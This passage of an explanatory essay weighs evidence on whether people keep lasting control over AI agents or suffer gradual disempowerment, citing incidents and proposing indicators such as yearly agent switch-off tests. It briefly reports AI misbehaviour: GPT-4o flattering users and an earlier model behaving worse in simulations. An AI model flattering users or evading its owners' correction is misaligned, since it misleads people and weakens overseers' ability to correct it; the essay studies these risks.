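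*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible intermediate stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. If such teams win work because they are efficient, but their human members have stopped using their own judgment, important work could drift away from human values even while a person is nominally in charge.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as people organizing, governments reacting, and technologies meeting opposition. The Grok case fits this objection, since restrictions came only days after public anger and a regulator's investigation. Meta's scam ads fit it less well. Public pressure led to advertiser verification in Taiwan, but Meta's system sent some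 of the blocked ads to other countries, and the company shelved its plan to verify advertisers everywhere. Opposition can change what owners do, but it may have to be strong in many places at once.

The two sides also disagree about how long institutions will need people. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues think dependence on human work has kept institutions serving human interests. That dependence will continue if the gap lasts, but if agents close it, one of the main reasons to expect institutions to stay under human control will be gone.

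A forecaster should not count every loss of control as erosion. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so a temporary loss of control is not enough. OpenAI's weekend of problems with GPT-4o is therefore very weak evidence of erosion. So is the total number of incidents, which would probably rise under both forecasts as more people used agents. The observations in the table would help more.

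| What to observe | Result that would favor lasting control | Result that would favor erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Time an owner needs to end a harmful behavior after noticing it | It stays at days or weeks as agents become more capable | It grows, despite serious attempts |
| Time before anyone notices | Owners or auditors find failures quickly | Failures go unnoticed for months |
| Companies with strict human oversight | They keep their customers, or laws bind their rivals too | They lose business to companies that drop oversight |
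| Orders from courts and regulators | Owners comply and outside measurements improve | Owners try seriously and cannot comply |
| Switching agents off | Staff can take over the work | The organization can no longer function |

So far, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI ended the flattery within days, and Anthropic's newer models behaved better in simulations than Mythos 5, but one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Evidence on the last row would be the most useful. A bank or hospital could begin collecting it now by switching off its agents for a day each year, with safeguards for urgent work, and recording which tasks its staff could still do. If the list got shorter every year, that would favor Kulveit and colleagues' forecast, even if the agents had followed every instruction.
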